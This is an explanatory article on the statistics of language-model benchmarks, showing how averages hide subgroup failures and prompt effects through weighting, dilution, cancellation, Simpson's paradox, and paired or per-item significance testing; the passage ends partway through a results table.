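# How benchmark averages hide subgroup failures and the effects of prompts

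## What a benchmark score averages over

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the public usually sees the result as one percentage. That percentage is an average, so it can be high even if the model gets a particular question wrong every time.

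Suppose a benchmark of a thousand questions includes one about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres from home to get a car washed. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) prints this question with the right answer, which is to drive because the car has to be there too, and with typical wrong answers from chatbots, which recommend walking because the distance is so short. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put a 100-metre version to one model twenty times without further instructions and got the wrong answer every time. The question is worth a tenth of a percentage point on the benchmark, so a model that always fails it could score 90.0%, and an otherwise identical model that always passes it would score 90.1%.

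### Answers, items and conditions

Each question or task in a benchmark is an item. Three layers of averaging separate a model's answer to one item from the published percentage.

The lowest layer is repetition. A language model chooses its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much, so the same model can answer the same item correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for third-party testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, warns that some variation remains even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. The next layer is the average over items, which is the one people usually have in mind. The last layer is conditions: the instructions around the question, the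 question's wording and language, and the model's settings.

Prompt conditions can differ by very little. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. One condition opened with "Please answer the following question" and another with "I order you to answer the following question", while the question and its four options stayed the same. They collected 100 answers per question in each condition, or 19,800 answers per model, compared with 198 in a typical benchmark run.

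A benchmark item is only one way of wording a question. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, distinguish a question from its formulations, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" They hold the instructions, tools, settings and marking fixed and vary only the formulation. The share of formulations that a model gets right is then a property of the model and the question, and the benchmark's wording is one sample from those formulations.

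All of this fits into one quantity. The pass probability $p_i(c)$ is the chance that a given model answers item $i$ correctly under condition $c$. Nobody observes it directly. A tester estimates it by asking repeatedly and dividing the number of correct answers by the number of attempts. The aggregate score is a weighted mean of pass probabilities:

$$S = \sum_c v_c \sum_i w_i \, p_i(c)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of item $i$ and $v_c$ the weight of condition $c$, and each set of weights adds up to one. Most benchmarks use a single condition, in which case the outer sum disappears and the score is $S(c)$, a number that holds for that prompt and those settings. (Educational testing uses the same symbol differently. When Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, write $p_i$, they mean an item's average score across many models, which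 measures how easy the item is.)

Many sets of pass probabilities produce the same $S$. A model with a 0.9 chance of solving each of a thousand items scores 90% on average, and so does a model that always solves 900 of them and never solves the other 100. Jiang and colleagues compare publishing only the aggregate to reporting an exam average while withholding the item-level evidence, and the comparison seems fair.

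One can also ask which layer the variation comes from. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, treat each right or wrong answer as depending on the item, the prompt condition and the run, and split the total variance into three matching terms:

- differences between items, after averaging over prompts and runs;
- differences between prompts on the same item, after averaging over runs;
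- differences between runs when item and prompt both stay the same.

Distinguishing errors caused by the prompt from errors caused by chance requires running each item more than once with the same prompt. Romanou and colleagues used single runs, so they call their estimate of prompt sensitivity an upper bound.

More averaging also does not remove every source of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes variation that shrinks as testers add items, prompt variants and repetitions from the effects of choices such as temperature or scoring method. If every run uses the same temperature, adding more runs will not reduce the effect of that temperature on the score.

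The average can estimate different things depending on the purpose. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Both are usually estimated from the same plain mean, but generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different draw of questions would have given a different mean. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that repeating the same questions averages away the variation in a model's answers but not the variation from the choice of questions. A tester who asks the car-wash question a thousand times will therefore have a precise score for that question but still know very little about how the model handles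 errands in general.

### Weighting by item or by category

The weights $w_i$ determine how much poor performance on some of the items can lower the score. The table shows one set of answers to an invented benchmark of a thousand items in three categories, averaged in two ways.

| Category | Items | Correct | Category score | Weight if every item counts equally | Weight if every category counts equally |
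|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 600 | 570 | 95% | 60% | 33.3% |
| Reading | 350 | 315 | 90% | 35% | 33.3% |
| Everyday planning | 50 | 15 | 30% | 5% | 33.3% |
| **Resulting score** | **1,000** | **900** | | **90.0%** | **71.7%** |

The two scores differ by 18 points even though the model's answers are identical. With equal category weights, each planning item counts twelve times as much as each arithmetic item.

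When every item counts equally, groups with more items have more influence on the score. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, has far more items in some subjects than in others, and *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) objects that raw totals are therefore not an equitable summary. Some benchmarks avoid this problem by averaging within groups first. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a test of software that reads documents, computes a separate mean for each group of pages and combines the means with fixed weights, so adding pages to a group does not raise its influence. *AlphaEval* (2026) gives its six occupational domains equal weight, on the grounds that a system ready for production has to be competent in every domain. Human resources has 11 tasks and procurement and operations has 23, so a human resources task counts for about twice as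 much as a procurement and operations task.

When a benchmark weights its categories equally, two or three lucky answers in a small category can move the whole score. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, one more solved item raises the score of a ten-item group by 10 points and the score of the 484-item group by about 0.21.

Someone also has to choose the categories. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, acknowledges that arbitrarily splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. Category weighting also exposes a weakness only if that weakness has its own category. If the fifty planning questions were scattered among arithmetic and reading, the low score on them would be hidden under either scheme.

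Neither scheme has much to do with how people use models. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) notes that GLUE and SuperGLUE, two early collections of language tasks, take a roughly unweighted average over tasks, and that BIG-bench averages over 204 of them. MMLU reports an overall accuracy that does not weight subjects by how often people need them or by how serious a mistake would be. For someone who uses a model only to plan errands, the relevant number in the table is 30%.

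### What a prompt can change

A prompt is text that the model processes together with the question. Changing it changes $c$, and with it the pass probabilities. It does not change the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that are set during training and store what the model has learned (they are unrelated to the $w_i$ above), so the prompt has no effect once it is removed. A prompt affects every item that the tester attaches it to, including items the model was already getting right. If a prompt written with the car-wash question in mind is attached to every item in a thousand-item benchmark, it therefore affects all thousand and may lower the pass probability on some of them.

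Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, through prompts, settings or tools, without retraining it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines it slightly more broadly, as unlocking or enhancing abilities after training. It warns that testers can underestimate a model if the default settings leave an ability unused, and overestimate it if they keep adjusting the prompt until the model gets the test items right. It recommends tuning the prompt on one set of items and reporting the score on another set that the tester has not looked at.

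The choice of prompts also depends on whether the tester wants to compare prompts or find out what a model can do. Comparing prompts requires keeping everything else constant. Finding each model's best performance may require different prompts for different models, since a poor result from an unsuitable prompt is little evidence of what a model can do. Some prompts also supply a fact that the model was meant to find. If an instruction mentions that the car must be at the car wash, a right answer is weak evidence that the model could have worked that out alone.

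A wrong answer, then, can have three quite different explanations:

1. The ability is absent. The model lacks the knowledge or cannot do the reasoning, and no fair prompt will produce the right answer reliably.
2. The ability is present, but the model does not use it under this condition. Another prompt brings it out.
3. The answer varies by chance. The model gets the item right on some attempts and wrong on others, and the tester happened to see a wrong one.

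A single "incorrect" mark could have any of these three causes. Repeating the question under the same condition tests for chance: if the answers are sometimes right, $p_i(c)$ lies between 0 and 1. If they are always wrong, changing the condition may separate an unused ability from an absent one. Success under a new prompt that reveals nothing about the answer shows that the model had the ability, but failure under ten prompts shows only that those ten did not work. Faghih and colleagues therefore label an ability "absent" when the model fails on every wording they tried, without claiming that no wording could succeed.

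Guessing complicates this further. A model that picks at random has a pass probability of 0.25 on a question with four options and 0.5 on a choice between walking and driving. If driving is correct and a model recommends walking twenty times out of twenty, it does much worse than random guessing, which suggests that something in the question consistently leads it to the wrong answer.

### When an item counts as solved

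When a model answers each item several times, a plain mean gives an item with 40 correct answers out of 100 a score of 0.4. The alternative is to count an item as passed only if its share of correct answers reaches a threshold, and the choice of threshold changes what the benchmark score measures.

The most lenient standard, usually called pass@k, requires at least one right answer in k attempts. It suits work in which a person or a program can check the attempts and keep the good one. The strictest standard requires every attempt to be right. Meincke and colleagues recommend it where no error is tolerable. They suggest requiring 90 right answers out of 100 where human-level error is acceptable, and 51 out of 100 where a user would ask several times and take the majority answer. They distinguish this majority standard from consensus, which takes the most frequent answer even if it falls short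 of a majority. With four options, 26 right answers out of 100 can be enough for consensus. An item with 40 right answers and 20 for each of the three wrong options would pass under consensus and pass@100 but fail the other three standards.

The thresholds can also reverse a comparison between models. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts at an item is $1-(1-p_i)^k$, and the chance that all $k$ succeed is $p_i^k$. Suppose the two models from earlier, both with a mean of 90%, get five attempts per item. The model with a 0.9 chance on every item gets at least one right answer on 99.999% of items, but gets all five right on only 59%. The model that always solves 900 items and never solves the rest stays at 90% on both measures. Which model is better depends on whether the user can try again. Faghih and colleagues apply the same two formulas to attempts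 that differ in wording, and note that at $k=2$ the two measures always add up to twice the mean, so if two models have equal means, the one that scores higher on one measure scores lower on the other by the same amount.

The choice of standard also affects how effective a new prompt appears. A prompt that raises an item's pass probability from 0.55 to 0.95 will usually make no difference under the majority standard, which the item already met, but will usually turn a failure into a pass under the 90% standard.

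## How an average can stay still while a subgroup changes

A tester who runs a benchmark with and without a prompt usually reports the difference between the two scores. That difference is also an average, and we can split it into parts with a little algebra.

Take a benchmark of $N$ equally weighted items, and let $\Delta p_i$ be the change in item $i$'s pass probability when the tester adds the prompt. The score is the mean of the pass probabilities, so the change in the score is the mean of the changes:

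$$\Delta S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Delta p_i$$

Now sort the items into subgroups, which are sets of items that share a stated feature, so that each item belongs to exactly one. If subgroup $g$ has $n_g$ items with an average change of $\Delta_g$, those items contribute $n_g \Delta_g$ to the sum. Dividing by $N$ gives

$$\Delta S = \sum_g s_g \, \Delta_g, \qquad s_g = \frac{n_g}{N}$$

The change in a benchmark's average is the sum of each subgroup's change multiplied by its share of the items. This is true for any benchmark and any way of dividing the items into subgroups, if both runs score the same items.

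The same equation appears in a 1915 paper by Karl Pearson and J. F. Tocher, described in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015), a history of methods for comparing death rates. Pearson and Tocher adjusted two populations to the same age structure and wrote the difference between the adjusted death rates as a weighted mean of the differences at each age. Comparing adjusted rates can miss cases where one population has higher death rates at some ages and lower rates at others, so they preferred a test that also detects this pattern.

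*More Context, Same Budget* (2026) tested a method of retrieving the text that a model needs to answer a question. The success rate rose by 28.7 points on 5,918 "bridge" questions, which link two facts through a third, and by 4.2 points on 1,487 comparison questions. Bridge questions make up 79.9% of the total, so the overall gain is 0.799 × 28.7 + 0.201 × 4.2, or 23.8 points. Someone who planned to use the method for comparison questions and saw only the overall gain would expect nearly six times the improvement measured on those questions.

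### Dilution

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 items in a benchmark are trap items, which are questions like the car-wash one, where a conspicuous detail points to the wrong answer. Without a prompt, the model gets 1 of the 20 trap items and 899 of the other 980 right. The table shows this starting point and two possible results of adding a prompt.

| | Items | Right before | Right after, other items unaffected | Right after, 16 other items broken |
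|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap items | 20 | 1 (5%) | 17 (85%) | 17 (85%) |
| Other items | 980 | 899 (91.7%) | 899 (91.7%) | 883 (90.1%) |
| **All items** | **1,000** | **900 (90.0%)** | **916 (91.6%)** | **900 (90.0%)** |

If the prompt doesn't affect the other items, an 80-point improvement on trap items raises the benchmark score by 0.02 × 80 = 1.6 points. This is dilution, in which a large effect in a small subgroup becomes a small effect in the average.

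A gain of 1.6 points is also easy to mistake for chance. If the tester treats the two runs as independent samples of 1,000 answers, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of its random variation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.900 \times 0.100 + 0.916 \times 0.084}{1000}} \approx 0.013$$

or 1.3 points. The gain is about 1.2 standard errors, and most researchers would not count that as a detectable effect. (The runs are not really independent, since they use the same items, and a test on the paired results is more sensitive.)

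A subgroup's share of the benchmark also limits how much it can change the average. Twenty trap items in a thousand can move the score by at most 2.0 points, and even a prompt that took them from 0 right to all 20 right would produce a difference of only about 1.6 standard errors. A larger benchmark reduces the noise but doesn't make the effect on the average any larger. With 10,000 items, 200 of them traps, a 1.6-point gain would be 3.9 standard errors, so a tester could be confident that the score had changed but still consider the change too small to matter.

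### Cancellation

In the last column of the table, the same prompt corrects the answers to 16 trap items and causes wrong answers on 16 non-trap items. An item that goes from wrong to right is a recovery, and one that goes from right to wrong is a regression. The net change is recoveries minus regressions, which is zero here, and the churn is their sum, which is 32 items. Only the net change affects the benchmark score, so the score stays at 90.0%.

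The prompt broke 16 items, exactly as many as it fixed, but these regressions are hard to find even after the tester separates the two groups. Accuracy on trap items rises from 5% to 85%, while accuracy on the others falls from 91.7% to 90.1%, a drop that looks negligible beside the gain. If all 16 broken items were questions about medicine doses, they would be a serious failure in a subgroup that nobody had thought to label.

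Two models can also have nearly equal averages but very different scores on particular tasks. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) compares a Phi model with a DeepSeek model on 5,761 items. Phi got 3,253 right and DeepSeek 3,239, a difference of 14, but on 2,158 items exactly one of the two was right. If each model's right answers were scattered at random over the items, there would be about 2,830 such items, so these models agree more than unrelated ones would. Phi scored 92.0% on adjective order, against DeepSeek's 56.0%, but only 21.6% on recognising geometric shapes, against DeepSeek's 55.6%.

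The ranking of two models can also reverse from one category to another. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorts questions from many benchmarks by subject and reports that 29.5% of model pairs swap places between science and the art and sports category. The overall order of those pairs therefore depends partly on how the categories are weighted.

### The ecological fallacy

Inferring from an unchanged score that a prompt does nothing is an example of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from a figure that describes their group. Social scientists gave it the name because they kept finding it in data about places, where you can't learn much about a particular resident from the regional average.

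An unchanged average limits how many individual results can have changed. If a model scores 90.0% on the same 1,000 items before and after a change, it got 100 items wrong at the start, so at most 100 can have gone from wrong to right, and the same number must have gone from right to wrong. The total number of changed results could be any even number from 0 to 200, and the two scores give no reason to favour 0.

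A subgroup's average can also hide differences between its items. Accuracy on the 20 trap items rose by 80 points because 16 went from wrong to right, while one stayed right and three stayed wrong. The example assumes that the same 899 other items were right before and after the prompt, but the total would also be 899 if some of those items became wrong and an equal number of others became right.

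In real tests of prompts, too, Meincke and colleagues found that polite and commanding wordings affected results on single questions, but these effects disappeared in the overall average.

A single score can mislead in the same way even when the prompt stays the same. *SyntaxBench* (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, whether strings of letters were palindromes. The model was right on 96.5% of non-palindromes but only 43.0% of palindromes, because it leaned heavily towards answering "no". From its overall accuracy of 69.75%, a reader might conclude that it was moderately unreliable on every string.

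### Items already at 0% or 100%

A model's score cannot rise on items it always gets right or fall on items it always gets wrong. Researchers call these limits the ceiling and the floor. Items at either limit still count in the denominator, so they dilute any change in the other items.

Questions that every model or no model answers correctly can make up most of a benchmark. In *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026), a test on traditional Chinese fortune-telling, all six models got 1,118 of 2,492 questions right, and none got another 204 right. Any difference between two models' scores therefore comes from the remaining 1,170 questions, 47% of the total. A 10-point gap on those questions would appear as a 4.7-point gap in the overall score.

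The ceiling and the floor also affect the balance between gains and losses, since only wrong items can recover and only right items can regress. Let $a$ be the share of items that were right before the change, $r$ the share of wrong items that recover, and $h$ the share of right items that regress. Then

$$\Delta S = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

At a score of 90%, there are nine right items for every wrong one, so the average stays the same whenever $r = 9h$. In the last column of the table, the prompt repaired 16% of the wrong items (16 of 100) and broke 1.8% of the right ones (16 of 900). The same two rates would raise the score of a model that starts at 40% by almost 9 points. A tester who tried the prompt on both models might conclude that it only works on weak ones, even though it repairs and breaks items at the same rates in both.

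*The Wording Effect* (2026) reports this kind of asymmetry after rewording the problems in three benchmarks for eight models. Mistral-7B, a weak model on hard mathematics problems, had 37.6% drift towards right answers and 9.0% towards wrong ones. Strong models mostly lost right answers. One score of 93.4% on the original wording rose only to 99.2% when a problem counted as solved if the model got any wording right, and fell to 38.2% when the model had to get every wording right. Part of that fall occurs because the strict standard gets harder to meet with each added wording.

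A floor effect can also be mistaken for an effect of difficulty. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added irrelevant information to graduate economics problems. Accuracy fell by 19.5 points on problems rated 2 for difficulty and by 8.8 points on those rated 8. Models may be more easily misled on problems they treat as routine, or hard problems may simply have less accuracy to lose. The paper argues against the second explanation on the grounds that accuracy on the hardest quarter was 38.1% without the irrelevant information, well above zero. This is some evidence against a floor effect but does not rule one out, because 38.1% is an average. If the models always solved some of these problems and never solved the rest, more than three fifths of them would already be at the floor, where accuracy cannot fall further.

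### A changed mix of items

So far, we have assumed that both runs score the same items. If the items differ, the score can change even when the model's performance on each item stays the same.

Suppose a tester scores prompt A on 900 easy items and 100 hard ones, and prompt B on 500 of each.

| | Easy items | Right | Hard items | Right | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 900 | 90% | 100 | 30% | 84.0% |
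| Prompt B | 500 | 92% | 500 | 35% | 63.5% |

Prompt B does better on both easy and hard items, but its total is 20.5 points lower. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds in every subgroup disappears or reverses in the combined data. Edward Simpson described it in 1951, after earlier papers by Karl Pearson and Udny Yule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) presents his example, in which a medical treatment and its control both succeed in 50% of cases. Treated men do better than untreated men (61% to 57%), and treated women do better than untreated women (44% to 40%). The overall rates are equal because women recover less often in these data and make up more of the treated group (27 of 40) than of the untreated group (5 of 12).

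Once the shares can differ, the identity needs a second term:

$$S_B - S_A = \sum_g s_g^B\,(p_g^B - p_g^A) + \sum_g (s_g^B - s_g^A)\,p_g^A$$

Here $p_g^A$ is the score of subgroup $g$ under prompt A, and $s_g^A$ is its share of the items scored under A. The first sum measures the change in performance, using B's mix of items. The second measures the change in mix, using A's performance. The sums are +3.5 and −24.0 points, for a total of −20.5. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) traces this split to the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, who used it to separate differences in death rates from differences in age.

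The size of each part depends slightly on whose mix the tester uses as the reference. With A's mix, the performance term is +2.3 instead of +3.5. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which applies the method to job advertisements, reports a three-part version that keeps this difference (1.2 points here) as a separate interaction term, and Kitagawa's symmetric version, which divides it equally between the two parts. For the two prompts, the symmetric version gives +2.9 for performance and −23.4 for mix. In every version, prompt B is better and the mix accounts for the whole fall.

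If both prompts are tested on the same items and the tester scores every answer, then $s_g^A = s_g^B$ for every subgroup and the second sum is zero. The total is then a weighted sum of the subgroup changes, with no negative weights, so a prompt that does better in every subgroup must do better overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the general result that a reversal requires the subgroups to be unevenly distributed between the two conditions. It also notes an exception for effects measured as odds ratios instead of percentage-point differences, since the overall odds ratio can lie outside the range of the subgroup odds ratios even when the subgroups are evenly distributed.

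Researchers sometimes use the term "Simpson's paradox" more loosely. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) studied whether training a model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The pooled results showed no such spillover, but the results by context showed significant losses on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox, but if the researchers scored the same questions before and after training, dilution and cancellation describe it better, and rebalancing the mix of questions would not remove the losses.

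### How the mix changes in practice

Unequal coverage can make averages misleading. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) compared ways of prompting models on ten multiple-choice datasets. They ran the plain prompt on every model but ran chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step, on only some of them. Averaged over every combination of model and dataset on which it ran, the plain prompt scored 60.79%. The same average for chain-of-thought, calculated from their results, is about 58.7%, which makes it look harmful. On the combinations that both prompts share, the plain prompt averages about 55.8%, so chain-of-thought is almost 3 points better. The plain prompt's extra runs were mostly on strong reasoning models, which raised its overall average. The overall averages would mislead a reader as badly as Simpson's paradox, although this is not quite an example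 of it, because the plain prompt was also ahead by a trivial 0.14 points in one of the two groups of models. For this reason, Preet and colleagues use the matched comparison as their main result.

Revising a benchmark also changes its mix of questions. *Jais 3* (2026) describes an audit that removed 18.2% of the questions in MedAraBench, an Arabic medical benchmark. Scores rose by an average of 9.26 points, and by 14.27 for one model, although no model's answers changed. The models must have scored about 51 points lower, on average, on the removed questions than on the remaining ones. Model rankings hardly moved because the audit removed the same questions for every model, but comparing a score from the old version with one from the new version can mislead.

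The least visible cause is dropping answers from the count. Suppose a tester runs two prompts on the same 500 easy and 500 hard items, with the same accuracies as before, but prompt A causes the model to refuse 400 of the hard ones. If the tester discards refusals, prompt A has 480 right answers out of 600, or 80.0%, and prompt B has 63.5%. If the tester counts refusals as wrong, prompt A has 480 out of 1,000, or 48.0%, which is lower than prompt B's score.

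In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) asked three Claude models which of two medical passages was more relevant to a query. On identical prompts, Sonnet refused 24.7% of the time, Opus 5.1% and Haiku never. The researchers point out that rewording a prompt can change whether a model answers, so a tester who discards refusals is selecting items based on an effect of the rewording being tested. When they restricted their analysis to the 187 of 250 items that all three models answered under both wordings, their estimates of how much rewording affected each model barely changed. But when they allowed for every possible value of Sonnet's missing verdicts, the share of items on which it gave the same verdict under both wordings could be anywhere from 48.6% to 74.6%.

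Technical failures cause the same problem. The models in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) gave valid answers to between 50% and 100% of the questions. Safety filters, rate limits and failed runs caused the gaps, and the researchers kept only the 29 of 36 models that had answered at least 95%. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), a study of document classification, one model gave unreadable answers for 9 of 38,377 documents, and Mistral 7B did so for 2,771. Excluding such documents raised Mistral 7B's accuracy by about three points under each prompt but did not change the prompts' ranking.

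Some benchmarks prevent the problem by counting every missing answer as wrong. *JMed48k* (2026), a set of Japanese medical licensing questions, does so explicitly to stop models from raising their scores by abstaining on difficult items. *MuLA-Bench* (2026), a test of audio understanding, always divides by its full 5,038 items and reports each model's share of valid answers separately (the lowest was 94.46%). However, the score then combines two abilities, answering correctly and answering in the required form. A tester can instead compare only the items with valid answers in both conditions, as *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) does across languages. This also keeps the mix of items equal, but the result applies only to those items.

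### Possible and common are different claims

This algebra doesn't show how often averages hide subgroup changes. Many combinations of subgroup changes can produce the same change in the average score, including zero. The identity gives no reason to expect one combination over another, so an unchanged average may well mean that no subgroup changed.

Full reversals are probably rare. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) cites a calculation that about 2% of all possible tables with two conditions, two outcomes and two subgroups contain one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a range of 0 to 3% from the same research but casts doubt on how far it applies to real data, which researchers can divide into subgroups in many ways. Each additional way of dividing the same results gives them another chance to find a reversal.

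Dilution and cancellation don't require such a coincidence, but how much they distort a score varies by benchmark. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) removed items that were too similar, which rebalanced the mix of topics. Scores shifted significantly on benchmarks where performance had been uneven across topics and tended to stay stable on the others.

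## Telling a real change on one item from sampling noise

The examples so far have counted an item as changed if it went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. But a language model's answers vary from run to run, so some items will change even if the tester only reruns the benchmark.

### Why one answer per item is too few

Suppose an item has the same pass probability $p$ under two prompts, and a tester collects one answer under each. The two results differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 18% for $p = 0.9$ and 50% for $p = 0.5$. If a model has a 0.9 chance of passing each of a thousand items, about 180 results will change between two runs of the same prompt, roughly 90 in each direction. A model that always solves 900 of the items and never solves the other 100 has the same expected score, but none of its results will change.

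The marks on some items change between runs even at temperature zero. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran a small Llama model twice on 25,282 questions with exactly the same command, and the mark changed on 1.3% of them, or about 330. Different hardware or serving software raised this to as much as 2.8%. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total, and that order can depend on the hardware and on which requests the server processes together.

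The remedy is to ask each question several times. If a model answers an item $K$ times, the estimated pass probability has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

The difference between two conditions with the same $p$ has a standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times as large:

| Pass probability | 1 answer per condition | 10 answers | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

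Researchers usually treat a difference as real only if it is at least about two standard errors. For an item the model answers correctly about half the time, that means a change of about 44 percentage points with ten answers per condition and 20 points with fifty. Halving the standard error takes four times as many answers, and even fifty answers to each of a thousand items under two prompts is 100,000 answers.

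Repeated answers can also help measure how difficult each item is and find items with a wrong answer key. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) uses them for both, though its method for finding wrong keys had a true positive rate of only about 50%.

### McNemar's test

A tester who only wants to know whether the overall score changed often needs just one answer per item from each run, as long as the runs are compared item by item. In the 1,000-item example, where a prompt raised the score from 90.0% to 91.6%, treating the runs as independent samples gave a difference of only 1.2 standard errors.

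In 1947 Quinn McNemar pointed out that when two results come from the same cases, only the cases on which they disagree matter. If a prompt has no net effect, each changed item is equally likely to be a recovery or a regression, like a coin toss. The prompt in the example produced 16 recoveries and no regressions. With no net effect, the chance of all 16 changes being recoveries is 1 in 65,536, and the chance of all 16 going the same way, in either direction, is 1 in 32,768, so the result is strong evidence of a real gain.

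With $b$ recoveries and $c$ regressions, McNemar's statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

which is 256/16 = 16 here. Its square root, 4, is the size of the gain in standard errors. The answers are the same as before, but the standard error of the difference is now $\sqrt{b+c}/N$, or 0.4 points, instead of 1.3. The independent-samples formula allows for the possibility that one run happened to get easier questions, and this can't happen if both runs use the same ones. Kübler and colleagues calculate that for a model with about 50% accuracy and 10% of marks changed, ignoring the pairing makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large.

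In the version of the example where the prompt fixed 16 items and broke 16 others, McNemar's statistic is zero, so there is no evidence of a net change even though 32 items changed. The test measures the balance between recoveries and regressions, not the total number of items that changed.

Kübler and colleagues tested compressed versions of the same Llama model, which store some numbers in 8 bits to save memory and time. In one version 8.7% of the marks changed, and in another 9.0%. The first version's changes were almost evenly balanced (about 1,100 each way, by my arithmetic from their rates), and the test found no sign of damage. The second version had roughly 1,240 losses and 1,040 gains, a drop of 0.79 points. The test gave a p-value of 0.000017, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference.

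They also argue that there is no principled null hypothesis about the number of changed marks, because some marks change even when the model hasn't. This is right for a single run of each version. However, a tester can estimate the background rate by running the original prompt twice, and 32 changed items would be much stronger evidence of a real effect if the rerun changed 3 items than if it changed 30.

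Pairing removes the noise that comes from some questions being harder than others, but not the noise in the answers. If every item had a pass probability of 0.9, the 180 or so chance changes would give a standard error of $\sqrt{180}/1000$, or 1.3 points, the same as the independent-samples formula gives. Wang measured both kinds of noise on many pairs of models and found that in paired comparisons, the noise in the answers is typically larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of single answers can detect a difference between two models near 50% only if it is at least 11 points. Either pairing or averaging many answers per problem lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

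### Testing every item at once

McNemar's test gives one result for the whole benchmark. To find out which items changed, a tester has to collect repeated answers and test each item separately. At the usual threshold of $p < 0.05$, an unchanged item has up to a 5% chance of looking changed. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the example of 60 tests, which would produce about 3 false positives even if no real effect existed. Testing a thousand items would produce about 50.

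The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of a thousand items would need $p < 0.00005$. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it misses many real changes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the flagged items. The tester sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05 \times k/m$, and flags the first $k$ items. If the hundredth smallest of a thousand p-values is below 0.005, the tester can flag at least a hundred items and expect no more than about 5% of the flags to be wrong.

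### Fifty answers per item on three GPT models

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, applied this approach to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They changed the model and kept the prompts and settings fixed, so their results are about upgrades, not prompts, but the same statistics apply to both. In July and August 2026, they ran each of 900 items 50 times on each model, for 135,000 answers in total.

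To avoid filling the test with items that models almost always or almost never get right, they screened eleven candidate benchmarks with 30 items each and counted the items on which at least one model scored between 10% and 90%. Some well-known benchmarks had few such items, including GPQA Diamond with 8 out of 30 and MMLU-Pro with 2. They selected SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge, 500 items), the hard part of Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics, 100 items) and IFBench (following exact instructions, 300 items). They acknowledge that the resulting rates of change apply to benchmarks with many such items and shouldn't be read as rates for ordinary workloads.

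For each pair of models, they classified every item as follows:

1. Fisher's exact test compares the two counts of right answers out of 50, and gives the probability of a gap at least this unlikely if the pass probability had stayed the same.
2. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate to 5% within each benchmark.
3. An item that passes also has to have moved by at least 20 percentage points. It then counts as reliably improved or reliably regressed.
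4. Of the remaining items, those whose 95% confidence interval lies entirely within 20 points of zero count as practically equivalent, and the rest as inconclusive.

This standard is demanding. An item that goes from 25 right answers to 35 moves 20 points, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.07. An item that starts at 25 needs to reach roughly 40 to pass. Because the test is so strict, the 20-point minimum makes little difference. Lowering it to 10 points raises the share of SuperGPQA items that changed between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 only from 13.2% to 13.6%.

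| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in score (points) | Reliably improved | Reliably regressed | Total changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 23.0% |
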